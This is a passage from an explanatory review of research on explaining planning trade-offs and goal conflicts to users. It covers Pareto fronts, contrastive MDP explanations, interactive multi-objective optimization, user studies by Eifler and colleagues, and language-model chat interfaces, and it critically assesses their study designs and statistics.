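There is little evidence so far about how much any of these repairs helps people. The plant-layout researchers first ran an evaluation on two real applications, then added a third application and a qualitative study of experts from different fields. A qualitative study can reveal what experts find confusing or useful, but it cannot show whether they make better plans than they would with another kind of help. Eifler had not yet tested relaxation explanations with users, but proposes a study of whether they help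 people make better trade-offs.

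## How are trade-offs explained when goals are met by degrees?

So far, each goal has been either met or missed, but many things people want from a plan are matters of degree. A journey can be quicker, safer or cheaper, and a plan rarely rules out any of these completely. The user needs to know how much of one they would have to give up to get more of another.

Suppose the parent and children can travel to the match in four ways:

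| Way to travel | Minutes late | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 0 | $10 |
| Shared taxi | 6 | $6 |
| Bus, with a family pass | 10 | $0 |
| Bus, then a taxi | 7 | $8 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The shared taxi dominates the bus followed by a taxi, because it is cheaper and quicker. The other three options make up the Pareto front, the set of options that no available option dominates.

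The front also shows whether yes-or-no limits on these objectives conflict. If the parent insists on being at most five minutes late and spending at most $5, the limits conflict because no option on the front meets both. Limits of seven minutes and $7 do not conflict, because the shared taxi meets both. Checking the front is enough, because if a dominated option meets a set of limits, some option on the front meets them too.

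The parent can see all three options on the front in the table. A planner may have thousands of options on its front, so it has to select which ones to show.

### What a better value would cost

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, choose a few alternatives and compare the proposed plan with each. Their example is a robot that crosses a building to make a delivery. It should arrive soon, avoid collisions, and keep out of private areas. Since the robot may or may not hit an obstacle on a given stretch, they use a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action has several possible outcomes with known probabilities. The planner minimizes a weighted sum of the expected costs:

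k₁ × travel time + k₂ × collisions + k₃ × intrusiveness

The designer sets the weights in advance, so they may not match the user's priorities. The explanation has three parts:

1. The system reports the plan's expected value on each objective, such as ten minutes and 0.8 collisions. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the system reports how often each level occurs, for example "somewhat intrusive" at two locations.
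2. For each objective, the system looks for a plan that does better. It sets a limit somewhat below the current value, then finds the plan within that limit that has the lowest weighted cost on the other objectives. If no improvement is possible, it tells the user that the value is already the best available.
3. The system reports what each alternative would gain and lose. One route might be five minutes shorter but add 0.4 expected collisions. It then adds that the robot rejected this route because the gain was not worth the loss.

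The gains and losses are facts about the available plans, but the final judgment only reflects the planner's weights. A user can therefore agree that the gains and losses are accurate and still reject the judgment.

If the second step requires only a tiny improvement, the alternative may be almost identical to the proposed plan, and if it requires too large an improvement, there may be no plan that achieves it. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore let the planner miss the required limit at a penalty, as long as the alternative is no worse than the original plan on that objective. They leave the choice of limit and penalty to whoever applies the method, but suggest that the limit could come from the user's own question, such as what it would take to arrive three minutes earlier.

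The method has a weakness when there are three or more objectives, because the planner's weights still determine how an alternative balances the others. For example, one quicker route might involve more collisions, while another might pass through private offices. The system shows whichever route scores better under the planner's weights. If those weights penalize intrusiveness heavily, a user who doesn't mind disturbing people may never see the route they would prefer.

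### Can users tell that a plan does not suit them?

Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant received a price list representing a hypothetical user's priorities, such as $1 per second of travel time. They judged whether the robot's plan was the best available for that user and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. Each participant judged three plans, plus an easy one that served as a check. The robot had planned with the user's prices in half of the scenarios, and with randomly chosen weights that did not match those prices in the other half.

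Everyone saw the route on a map, along with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. The treatment group also received the explanation, with one to three alternatives. Of the 106 people recruited, seven failed the checks, which left 49 in the control group and 50 in the treatment group.

The task is much easier when the user is shown an alternative. Suppose a collision costs the user $500, and the alternative route is five minutes shorter but adds 0.4 collisions. The shorter time saves $300 and the extra collisions cost $200, so if the two routes are equally intrusive, the robot's plan is not the best. At $1,000 per collision, the extra collisions would cost $400, and the user would prefer the robot's plan to this alternative. Participants in the control group had to find such routes on the map themselves and estimate their values.

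The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. The paper's discussion describes this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but odds are not probabilities. The paper gives no raw percentages, but its regression implies roughly these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

| Robot's plan | Without explanation | With explanation |
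|---|---|---|
| Matched the user's priorities | 68% | 89% |
| Did not match them | 44% | 75% |

Explanations also raised confidence by 0.42 points, from about 2.8 to 3.3. A combined score, which counted confidence as positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones, rose by 1.72 on a scale from −4 to 4. Both differences were statistically significant.

The most worrying result is that people who saw an unsuitable plan without alternatives were right only 44% of the time, yet they were just as confident as people who saw a suitable one.

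These results have limited reach because the price lists gave participants the exact value of each objective, whereas real users often have to work this out as they go. The study therefore shows that alternatives help people check a plan against known priorities, but not that they help people form priorities. The control group also received no reasons for the plan, so the study cannot separate the effect of seeing trade-offs from that of a good rationale.

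Other methods explain one action at a time. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, asked 100 people to rate seven kinds of explanation for a robot's route. Giving a reason for a move, such as that it leads to the shortest route, raised people's ratings of their understanding and trust. Explaining only the most important moves saved time but lowered both ratings. The study did not test whether participants could recognize an unsuitable route, and saying that a route is the shortest leaves out any extra risk to pedestrians. Reward decomposition, a method from reinforcement learning, shows such trade-offs by splitting an action's expected reward into parts, such as speed and safety, so that users can compare two actions part by part. But as Sukkerd and colleagues point out, it compares individual actions, and a user choosing a route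 needs to compare whole plans.

### Options that no weighting selects

A simpler way to find alternatives would be to change the planner's weights and plan again. With positive weights, this always gives an option on the Pareto front, but it can't find every option on the front.

In the travel example, let *w* be the weight on lateness and 1 − *w* the weight on cost, with *w* between 0 and 1. The three options on the front then score:

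- taxi: 0*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10(1 − *w*)
- bus: 10*w* + 0(1 − *w*) = 10*w*
- shared taxi: 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6

The option with the lowest score wins. The bus scores at most 5 when *w* is at most one half, and the taxi scores at most 5 when *w* is at least one half. The shared taxi always scores 6, so it cannot win under any weighting, even though no other option dominates it.

A weighted sum never selects the shared taxi because it uses a fixed exchange rate between minutes and dollars. Switching from the taxi to the shared taxi saves $4 and adds six minutes. Switching from there to the bus saves another $6 and adds only four more minutes, which is a better deal. At a fixed rate, anyone willing to make the first switch would also make the second. But a parent may well not mind missing six minutes of the match and still hate to miss ten. If the shared taxi arrived four minutes late and cost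 $4, it would score 4 and be selected under equal weights.

An option may therefore exist even if no weighting selects it. A system could try a thousand weightings, find only the taxi and the bus, and wrongly tell the parent that avoiding a ten-minute delay costs $10. Setting a cost limit avoids this mistake, because the shared taxi is the least late of the options that cost at most $7. The method of Sukkerd and colleagues can find the shared taxi this way, but only as an alternative. Their planner chooses its proposal with a weighted sum, so no weights would make it propose the shared taxi. The price lists in their study also used fixed rates, so no participant had to judge a plan for a user who would want an option like the shared taxi.

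If the parent tosses a coin to choose between the taxi and the bus, the family arrives five minutes late and pays $5 on average, which beats the shared taxi on both objectives. This may be an improvement for someone who makes the trip every week, but not for a single match, because the family will either pay $10 or arrive ten minutes late. Sukkerd and colleagues consider only plans without such coin tosses, partly because the robot carries out each delivery only once.

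### Steering with targets

In interactive multi-objective optimization, users explore the front themselves instead of setting weights. Many of these methods use a reference point, a list of targets with one for each objective. *ParetoChat* (2026) presents an interface that connects a language model to such a method. Its guide to the procedure recommends starting without targets, judging the solutions returned, then submitting new targets and repeating.

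A common rule is to choose the option whose worst shortfall from the targets is smallest. Suppose the parent's targets are to be at most five minutes late and to spend at most $5, and the system treats a minute and a dollar as equally important. The taxi is $5 over the cost target, the bus is five minutes over the lateness target, and the shared taxi is over by only $1 and one minute. The system therefore chooses the shared taxi, which no weighted sum of lateness and cost could select.

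Users may still not understand why their targets led to a particular result. *Towards explainable interactive multiobjective optimization* (Misitano, Afsar and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with a method called R-XIMO. The method uses SHAP values, a standard way to divide a result among the inputs that produced it.

For example, suppose the parent sets targets of five minutes and $0. The system chooses the bus, which is ten minutes late, and the parent wonders why. To explain this, the system can compare the parent's targets with easier ones, here ten minutes and $10, and change them one at a time:

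| Lateness target | Cost target | Choice | Minutes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 | Shared taxi | 6 |
| 5 | $10 | Taxi | 0 |
| 10 | $0 | Bus | 10 |
| 5 | $0 | Bus | 10 |

Tightening the lateness target reduces the delay by six minutes if it happens first but has no effect if the cost target is already $0, so on average it reduces the delay by three minutes. Tightening the cost target adds four minutes if it happens first and ten if it happens second, an average of seven. The two averages add up to the four-minute increase in delay, from six minutes to ten. The parent can see that the cost target is responsible for the delay, and that raising it to $5 would bring back the shared taxi.

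The method can also use this to suggest how to change the reference point to improve a chosen objective, as Misitano (2021) describes in an earlier summary of the approach, *Explainable interactive multiobjective optimization*.

SHAP values describe how the optimizer responds to targets, not what the available options allow. The seven minutes in the example are an average over two cases rather than the change from any actual switch between options, and comparing with different targets could give a different number. Misitano and colleagues concluded that R-XIMO's explanations were sound, but this finding concerns their accuracy, and a separate test would be needed to find out whether people make better choices with them.

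A related method, XLEMOO, shows which features the preferred solutions share. *How to use the XLEMOO method as an interactive optimization method*, a tutorial for the optimization software DESDEO, applies it to the design of a car. The designer chooses the thickness of five reinforced parts, each between one and three millimeters. The aim is to keep down the car's mass, the acceleration of the passengers in a crash, and how far the crash pushes in the floor at their feet. XLEMOO gives the designer solutions and rules about the thicknesses. These rules help the designer reach a particular kind of solution, but do not show how much it would worsen the other objectives.

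### Trade-offs between probabilities

When actions have uncertain outcomes, the quantities to trade off include the chances of meeting each goal. The flight-planning example from Steinmetz and colleagues showed how thresholds can turn these chances into yes-or-no properties. Listing several thresholds for the same quantity also shows how much of one thing buys how much of another. In the same example, the shortest expected flight takes 2.45 time units. The researchers consider three limits on travel time:

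- With at most three units, no policy has any chance of avoiding the storm.
- With at most five, the chance of avoiding it cannot exceed 75.2%.
- With at most eight, the best possible chance of about 78% is no longer ruled out, but any policy with some chance of avoiding the storm still has at most a 36% chance of avoiding heavy traffic.

More time therefore increases protection from the storm, but only up to a point. It does not remove the conflict with avoiding traffic, which exists for every policy that reaches the airport.

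The answers are only as precise as the list of thresholds. If the user lists only an 80% chance of avoiding the storm, the system will report that this is impossible, and the user will not learn that 78% is achievable. Adding thresholds solves this problem but gives the solver more combinations to consider.

Steinmetz and colleagues propose two ways to find the conflicts: the system can test combinations of properties one by one, or it can first compute the whole Pareto front and look up each combination there. It finds the front using a weighted sum and a rule that each new policy must beat every earlier one on at least one objective. This rule recovers options that weights alone would miss. In the travel example with equal weights, the taxi and the bus tie for the best score. Suppose the system finds the taxi first. The next option must cost less than $10, and the bus has the best score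 among those that do. The third must also be less than ten minutes late, and the best remaining option is the shared taxi. The search then ends because no other option beats each of these three on at least one objective.

Computing the front first was less reliable. With a limit of 30 minutes for each of 1,047 test problems, the best version of the one-by-one method finished 497, while the best version of the front method finished 355. An ordinary planner found the highest possible chance of reaching the original goals in 921. The front method solved none of the 75 search-and-rescue problems because they had too many undominated policies with almost the same values. Once the front is ready, however, each explanation takes a fraction of a second, which could suit a user with many questions.

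Steinmetz and colleagues prove that deciding whether two or more properties can hold together is harder than finding a single policy, assuming that two complexity classes are different, as most researchers believe. The proof applies to policies that always choose the same action in the same situation. If policies may choose actions at random, the extra difficulty disappears, but the answers then describe averages that a user who acts only once may never experience.

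### Why one plan costs more than another

A user may know that a change would add ten minutes without knowing why. In *Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (2024), Krarup, Coles and colleagues find the cause by removing details from the planning problem until the difference disappears.

In one example, a driver has to deliver meat to one place and cereal to another, and the meat spoils after 22 minutes without refrigeration. The planner uses a refrigerated truck, delivers the cereal first, and finishes in 25 minutes. The user would rather use an ordinary truck, but then the driver has to deliver the meat first, and the whole trip takes 35 minutes. If the meat did not spoil, the ordinary truck could also finish in 25 minutes, so the extra ten minutes are due to spoilage.

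Many removals can close such a gap, and some of them make poor explanations. Krarup and colleagues later introduced two measures to tell them apart. Convergence is the share of the gap that a removal closes, and perturbation is the change in the original plan's cost as a share of that cost. In the delivery example:

| Detail removed | Refrigerated truck | Ordinary truck | Convergence | Perturbation |
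|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 min | 35 min | 0 | 0 |
| Spoilage | 25 min | 25 min | 1 | 0 |
| All driving times | 0 min | 0 min | 1 | 1 |

Removing the driving times closes the gap only by making the whole problem trivial. Even an explanation that scores well may not make sense. In the 2024 experiments, the first explanation the program found for the delivery problem was to ignore which truck the food was in. The refrigerated truck could then stay at the depot and keep the meat cold while the ordinary truck delivered it. The two plans took equally long, but a user would learn nothing useful from this explanation.

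Krarup, Coles and colleagues asked 20 people to explain why eight changes made a plan worse or impossible, to see which explanations people find natural (*How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, 2026). Of the 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause, while the other 37 only described the difference, for example by pointing out that the new plan had more steps. The researchers could match 151 explanations to details that a program could remove, and they then removed each detail. This closed the gap between the original and changed plans completely for 159 of the 265 reasons people gave, and for 127 of those it also left the cost of the original plan unchanged.

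People's explanations were sometimes wrong. For 48 of the reasons they gave, removing the detail cited made no difference. Many of these came from a question about a satellite, where participants blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument. The satellite could do this during other tasks, so it added no time. A program that tests each cause before reporting it would avoid this mistake. The study looked only at explanations people wrote, so it does not show whether reading one helps anyone choose a plan.

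The search for causes is also slow, because the program must solve two planning problems for every combination of details it tries. In the 2024 experiments, finding a first explanation took between 20 seconds and almost three hours. *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (2026) uses the results of the human study to guide the search toward removals that leave the original plan mostly intact. On problems where the methods being compared found an explanation, the fastest averaged 218 seconds, compared with 323 for a search without this guidance.

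## Do people choose better when they can see the conflicts?

Eifler and Hoffmann (2020) ran the first test of conflict explanations on people, reported in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*. They asked six planning researchers from their own group at Saarland University to plan deliveries for two trucks with little fuel. There were 11 plan properties, each worth one to three points, and each researcher had up to ten attempts to find a plan with a high total. Only three of the six could ask why a plan missed a property.

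All three participants who could ask questions reached 9 points, in an average of 6.3 attempts. In the group without questions, one person gave up after five attempts with a low score, while the other two used all ten attempts and averaged 8.5 points. If we leave out the person who gave up, one more point for one person would have made the groups' average scores equal. Eifler and Hoffmann describe the study as preliminary, and it was mainly useful for showing what the tool lacked. Almost everyone began by choosing goals that no plan could meet together, and the tool could not yet explain why.

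### A study with three planning tasks

For the 2022 study, Eifler and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They used three tasks with different sources of conflict:

| Task | What people planned | Why goals conflicted | Plan properties | Minimal conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Deliveries of five packages by two trucks | Fuel | 15 | 37 |
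| Parent's Afternoon | Family activities and errands | Opening and pick-up times, space in the car | 13 | 25 |
| Rovers | Measurements by a Mars rover | Energy, storage and time windows | 14 | 102 |

The conflict counts may not be exact. Eifler's thesis also breaks them down by size, and those numbers add up to 25 for Transport, 35 for Parent's Afternoon and 82 for Rovers. Either way, Rovers has by far the most.

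Eifler and colleagues used test runs to adjust the difficulty, because people don't need explanations if a task is too easy, and paid participants give up if it is too hard. They mostly used conflicts among three or more goals, because people can easily spot and remember a conflicting pair. They also tried to avoid properties that appear in a large share of the conflicts, since dropping one of those would solve most of the problem. These choices are sensible for an experiment, but they favor tasks in which explanations are likely to help.

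Each participant read a description, solved a small practice task, and then had up to 30 minutes for the main task. In each round, they ticked the goals they wanted to enforce. If there was a plan that met those goals, they saw which goals it met and missed. Only the explanation group could ask why the plan missed a goal or why there was no plan.

Every goal was worth a fixed number of points, and a progress bar showed how close the participant was to the highest possible total. Participants earned £5 plus a bonus for good plans. In an earlier version of the study, with 40 runs per task, Eifler and colleagues paid a bonus of £1.50 for reaching 60% of the maximum, £2.00 for 80%, and £2.50 for all of it. The solver and the explanations did not use the points.

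The tasks came in a fixed order: Transport, Parent's Afternoon, then Rovers. Eifler and colleagues invited people back for the later tasks so that some would gain experience with the tool, and kept each person in the same group throughout. About half took part in all three. The three results are therefore not independent, because 195 people account for all the runs.

The plan was 50 runs per group in each task. According to the thesis, the explanation group in Parent's Afternoon had 70, because Eifler added people there to compare newcomers with returning participants.

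### Scores over time

The researchers tracked each person's best score so far throughout each task. The explanation group's average was higher at every point in all three tasks, but the difference was not always large enough to rule out chance. Each p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

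| Task | After 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Parent's Afternoon | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rovers | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

In Parent's Afternoon, the explanation group had a significant lead for the whole session. In Transport, the groups did about equally well at first, but then the control group, which had no explanations, improved more slowly, and the gap was significant from about 15 minutes. In Rovers, the explanation group improved faster at first, but the control group caught up. Comparing medians instead of means shows the same pattern.

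Testing three tasks makes it more likely that a result will be significant by chance. A common correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.017, and the final results for Transport and Parent's Afternoon remain significant at that level. The size of the benefit from explanations is harder to judge, because the published results show average scores only as curves and don't give a figure for the gain.

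Eifler and colleagues suggest that people needed more experience with the tool to do well in Rovers, since it has the most conflicts and combines two sources of them. Returning participants in the explanation group scored higher there than newcomers in the same group. But among returning participants, the difference between those with and without explanations was not significant either (p = 0.40 at the end), with only about 25 people in each group. In the earlier version, returning participants did better than newcomers even without explanations. Participants also chose whether to return, so those who did may have been more motivated or better at the tasks.

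Experience mattered less in Parent's Afternoon, where newcomers with explanations soon did as well as returning participants. Among returning participants alone, the 39 in the explanation group also did better than the 38 in the control group (p = 0.04 at the end).

Some of the gain in Transport may have come from people staying longer on the task. Half of all participants spent no more than 12 minutes on a task, and the two groups usually stayed for similar lengths of time. In Transport, however, more people in the explanation group stayed for up to 15 minutes, which is about when the gap became significant. If the explanations kept people interested, that is a real benefit, but it is different from understanding the trade-offs better.

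### What people asked and how they felt about the answers

Participants typically requested between 6 and 12 plans and asked roughly one question per plan. Eifler found that they asked at least one question in just over half of the rounds that produced a plan. When no plan existed, they did so in 68% of rounds in Transport, 71% in Parent's Afternoon and 57% in Rovers. This makes sense because someone who has been refused a plan already knows there is a conflict and needs to find it. Newcomers tended to look at a few plans before asking anything.

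In the earlier version, people who asked more questions tended to score slightly higher, with a correlation of about 0.3 in every task, but none of these correlations was significant. Even if they are real, they may arise because people who try harder both ask more questions and score higher.

The explanation group rated the helpfulness of the answers at about 6 out of 7 in every task. They also tended to be more satisfied with their results than the control group, although only one of the three differences was significant. Both groups found the tasks fairly difficult.

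In one question, participants reported how confident they were that they knew which goals could be achieved together. This was the closest the questionnaire came to measuring whether they understood the conflicts, and the answers did not clearly differ between the groups in any task. By contrast, participants in the Amazon Mechanical Turk study by Sukkerd and colleagues became more confident when they saw alternatives, but they were judging one plan at a time.

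This result has innocent explanations. Neither group knew that the other version of the tool existed, so people could judge their confidence only by their own experience. Someone who has seen a long list of conflicts may also realize how many others there could be. But the scores are then the only evidence of better understanding, and people can score well without understanding much. They can ask about one valuable goal after another, follow each answer about what to drop, and keep the best result. A short final quiz on which sets of goals fit together would have tested understanding directly.

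A few people misunderstood the answers. In the earlier version, three users were unsure whether achieving one goal in a conflict ruled out just one of the others or all of them. Eifler and colleagues say it rules out all of them, because the conflicts are minimal. This is true only in the sense that the others cannot all be achieved together. To go shopping, for example, the parent has to give up the match or cooking, but not both. Since even the paper's explanation can be misread, it is not surprising that a plain list of goals confused some participants.

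When asked what explanations they would have liked, people in the control group mentioned conflicts between goals in 16% of their answers. 14% of the answers were about how the task worked, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to pick up, so some of the group's difficulties probably had little to do with conflicts. One person in the explanation group of the earlier version chose not to ask anything, saying they were "not a person who would like to ask questions".

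### The people who asked no questions

Eifler and colleagues left that kind of person out of the results. They removed anyone in either group who did not make a serious attempt at the task. In the explanation group, they also removed everyone who asked no questions. Their aim was to measure what the explanations do for people who use them, and they thought that some newcomers ignored the questions because the tool was complicated and time was short. The thesis gives the numbers removed:

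| Task | Removed from the explanation group | Removed from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 16 of 66 | 2 of 52 |
| Parent's Afternoon | 11 of 81 | 2 of 52 |
| Rovers | 6 of 56 | 1 of 51 |

This is a serious weakness in the design. Random assignment puts similar people in both groups, but the groups may no longer be similar if the researchers then remove people from one group for asking no questions when the other group could not ask any. Suppose a quarter of all participants make little effort and score 40%, everyone else scores 80%, and the explanations have no effect. The control group will average 70%. If the people who make little effort also ask no questions, the explanation group will average 80% after they are removed, and the explanations will appear to add ten points.

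We don't know how people who asked nothing would have scored, so the real bias may be much smaller. There is also some evidence that the bias does not explain all of the gains. The explanation group lost the largest share of people in Transport (24%), but its clearest gain was in Parent's Afternoon, where it lost 14%. In Rovers it lost 11% and had no significant gain. But more than half of the explanation group in Parent's Afternoon had already been through the stricter filter in Transport, so the bias could have carried over.

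The usual remedy is to compare all participants by the group they were originally assigned to, including those who ignored the explanations. This tests a slightly different question, whether offering people explanations helps, but that is what a designer needs to know. Eifler and colleagues have published their data, so if the files include the participants they removed, someone could run this comparison without a new experiment.

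### What the control group went without

The control group received no explanations of any kind. Eifler and colleagues had a good reason for this, because nobody had yet shown that conflict explanations were useful. But the study therefore can't separate the benefit of seeing conflicts from the benefit of getting any help at all. In 2020, Eifler and Hoffmann had mentioned combining their tool with one that explains a plan by comparing it with an alternative, partly to find out which explanation works better in which situation. The 2022 study did not compare the two kinds of explanation.

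Some answers that the explanation group received did not mention a conflict. If someone asked about a goal that the plan had missed only because they had not enforced it, the tool replied that the goal could be added. People in the control group could also find this out, but only by enforcing the goal and waiting for a new plan.

The tool answered questions immediately but had to compute each plan from scratch, so users could wait a considerable time for a plan. Eifler and colleagues chose tasks for which planning should take no more than 30 seconds, but four users of the earlier version still complained about the wait. In a 12-minute session, avoiding a few waits could noticeably affect the score.

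The published results do not separate replies that named a conflict from those that did not, so it is unclear how much each contributed. A better control group would get an instant yes or no when asking whether a goal can be added, without being told what it conflicts with. Any advantage the explanation group still had would then have to come from seeing the conflicts.

### Removing the plans and drawing the conflicts

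Once a system has found all the conflicts, it can check, without producing an example plan, whether a set of goals is achievable. In *Iterative Planning with MUGS Explanations* (2026), Schmalz, Groß and colleagues tested a version of the tool that does this. The check takes a few seconds, whereas computing a plan in their experiment took 25 seconds on average and up to five minutes.

They also tested a visual display, because users in 2022 had asked for something clearer than a list. It combines three charts:

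- a bar chart of how many conflicts each goal appears in
- a grid of how many conflicts each pair of goals shares
- a chart with a column for each conflict, in which colored circles mark its goals

For the five-hour afternoon, the bar for the match would be three units high and the other bars two. The grid would show that the match shares two conflicts with each of the other goals, while any two of the others share only one. A parent could see at a glance that the match is involved in the most conflicts.

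Schmalz and colleagues split 90 people into three groups of 30. One group used the 2022 version with plans and lists of conflicts, another had plans and the visual display, and the third had lists but no plans. Everyone could ask questions. Participants watched a video, passed a comprehension check, practiced, and then worked on all three tasks in one sitting, with 20 minutes for each. They received £18 and could earn up to £3 more per task. The researchers removed a person's result for a task if they asked fewer than two questions. This rule applied to all three groups and left 26 to 30 people in each.

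Neither change led to consistently better or worse scores. The only significant difference favored the version with plans over the version without them. It appeared from 12 minutes onward in one task, with p-values of 0.022 and 0.025 in the two tests. The paper is inconsistent about which task this was. It names Parent's Afternoon where it reports the tests, but Transport in the overview of the results and in the discussion.

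The inconsistency affects the interpretation. Schmalz and colleagues suggest that plans helped in Transport because a plan can happen to meet goals the user did not enforce, which sometimes turns a mediocre selection into the best one. If the difference was really in Parent's Afternoon, this explanation is for the wrong task. The difference may also be due to chance. The researchers compared two new versions with the old one on three tasks, and if neither change had any effect, six such comparisons would still produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time.

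Schmalz and colleagues' data are too limited to support their conclusion that example plans offer no advantage when people can see the conflicts. With about 28 people per group, their experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of roughly three quarters of a standard deviation or more, and the one difference they found was in favor of the plans.

More importantly, participants in the version "with plans" saw only which goals each plan met, not the plans themselves. The study therefore provides little evidence about Smith's argument that people discover what they want by reacting to a concrete plan. To react to a proposed afternoon, a parent would need to see that it involves collecting grandmother at four and getting home after seven.

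The visual display made no clear difference to scores. People who had it rated answers about missing goals as more helpful than people who had lists did, but their ratings did not differ in this way for answers about why no plan existed, even though those usually involve more conflicts. Schmalz and colleagues think some participants may not have fully understood the display, or the tasks may have been too small to need it. They suggest letting people select goals directly in the charts, which so far have appeared only as answers to questions. The study went to HAXP 2026, an ICAPS workshop on explainable planning, so it is best read as an early result.

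### Points instead of preferences

In all three studies, the researchers decided how many points each goal was worth. Eifler and Hoffmann acknowledge that this contradicts the assumption behind their method, that users find it hard to express their preferences as numbers. They assigned points because participants had no stake in the deliveries and would otherwise have had no reason to prefer one plan to another. The points also let them reward good plans and compare the groups. Fouilhé and colleagues later assigned points in their study of a language-model interface.

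Eifler and colleagues note that existing algorithms could have found the best plan from these points, but argue that the setup is still meaningful because people have to understand the conflicts to score well. This is partly convincing, because the scores measure how well people can find a good combination of goals when they know what each is worth, and steering a planner requires that ability.

But the setup prevents participants from reconsidering what matters to them, which is what goal-conflict explanations are mainly supposed to help people do. A participant for whom the match is worth five points cannot decide that it matters less, and would lose money by choosing as if it did. Participants also did not have to discover their own priorities and could not add goals missing from the list, although the full version of the tool allows users to add them.

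It is hard to guess how the results would change with real preferences. Explanations might help more, because they could change what people want as well as what they choose. Or they might help less, because people planning their own afternoon may stop at the first plan they like, while participants can see from a progress bar that a better one exists.

The choice of participants raises similar doubts, because the method is meant for experts. Eifler and colleagues write that NASA employees would have been ideal for the Rovers task, but that administrative obstacles made it impossible to recruit them. Paid volunteers were available in large numbers, and Parent's Afternoon gave them a problem they knew from everyday life. Eifler also argues that experts are not needed to test whether conflict explanations are useful in general.

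That seems right for whether people can use such answers, but the size of the benefit could be different for experts. They would have more time and a stronger reason to look for a good plan, whereas many participants in the earlier version left as soon as they reached 60% of the points and the first bonus. Experts might also already know the most important conflicts and so learn less from the explanations.

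A study could use participants' own preferences instead of assigned points without recruiting rover scientists. Eifler and Hoffmann mention students scheduling their courses for the next term, who have their own preferences and have to live with the result. Without points, the researchers would need another way to tell whether the explanations had helped. For example, they could show students some of the schedules they had not chosen and ask whether they would rather switch.

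## Can a language model carry the explanation?

In the studies so far, people picked from fixed questions and got back lists of goals. Some misread the lists, and others never asked anything. A language model could help with both problems, because people can question it in their own words and it can reply in ordinary sentences. But it can also describe a conflict wrongly in a confident tone. Researchers have therefore mostly used a solver to compute the conflicts and a language model to translate the user's question for the solver and the solver's result into prose.

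*Conversational Goal-Conflict Explanations in Planning via Multi-Agent LLMs* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2025) justifies this split by arguing that language models cannot plan reliably. That argument has quickly become outdated. The 2026 paper by Fouilhé and colleagues repeats it, but cites in support a study titled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. A better reason for the split is that a solver can back a conflict with a certificate, while a language model's answer alone gives the user nothing to check.

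### From a question to an answer

Suppose the current plan covers the match and cooking, which fill the parent's five hours, and the parent wonders about shopping. In the 2026 system, there are five components between the plan and the answer:

1. The question suggester looks at which goals the plan meets and misses and at what the parent has already asked. It then offers one to three questions as buttons. Fouilhé and colleagues added it after a pilot study in which laypeople often struggled to come up with questions. This parent ignores the buttons and types "Do I have the time to buy shoes?"
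2. The question translator works out which of the six question types this is and which goal it concerns. Here it should choose "can" and match buying shoes to shopping. The interface shows the parent this reading before the answer, so the parent has a chance to notice a mistake.
3. The goal translator is needed only if the question mentions something that is not on the list yet. For example, it turns "never bring kids shopping" into □¬at(kid, store), a temporal-logic formula that is true if no child is at the store at any step.
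4. The conflict computation uses ordinary planning software. It finds that shopping conflicts with doing both the match and cooking, and the language model has no influence on this result.
5. The explanation translator receives the parent's words, the formal question, the conflicts and the corrections. It might reply that there is no time for shopping as long as the parent keeps both the match and cooking, but that dropping either would make room.

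The formal answer to the "can" question about shopping is only "no", but the explanation translator also has the corrections, so it can add what would make shopping possible.

Follow-up questions go straight to the explanation translator, without a new computation. *IPEXCO* (Eifler and Fouilhé, 2025), which presents the platform behind these studies, gives an example with three conflicts of five, four and two goals. The user asks whether one goal is in all of them. The model correctly names the delivery of grandmother's groceries and confirms that dropping it would resolve all three conflicts. With fixed questions, the user would have to compare the lists by eye.

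The system handles questions about several goals poorly because it looks up each goal separately. Suppose the plan contains only the match, which leaves two hours, and the parent asks whether any other goals can be added. Cooking, shopping and the visit would each fit on their own, so the system gets a "yes" for all three. But there is only room for one of them, so a reply that simply lists all three would mislead the parent. In the study of this system, the question suggester often proposed this question, and "can" questions were by far the most common type in the chat.

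### Chat against fixed questions

Fouilhé and colleagues compared the chat with an interface that offered the six question types as fixed options and answered with complete lists. They recruited people through Prolific and kept the 131 who finished, tried at least two sets of goals (one of them achievable), and used the explanations at least once. This filter applied to both groups, so it is less worrying than the one in the 2022 study, which applied to only one group.

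After a practice task, participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's day with 19 goals, 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. Each goal was worth one to three points, but neither the solver nor the language model was given these values. The researchers had computed all the conflicts beforehand so that nobody had to wait.

| | Chat | Fixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
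| Average utility (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached the maximum | 10 | 9 |
| Average minutes on the task | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Average questions per person | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in utility was not significant. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with the chat to 1.8 points better, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. The chat group seemed to reach good results in fewer plans, especially early on, but this difference was not significant either, and it disappeared when the researchers measured progress by time. They suggest people in the chat group spent longer discussing each plan. The extra discussion could still be worthwhile where computing a new plan takes a lot of time or computing power.

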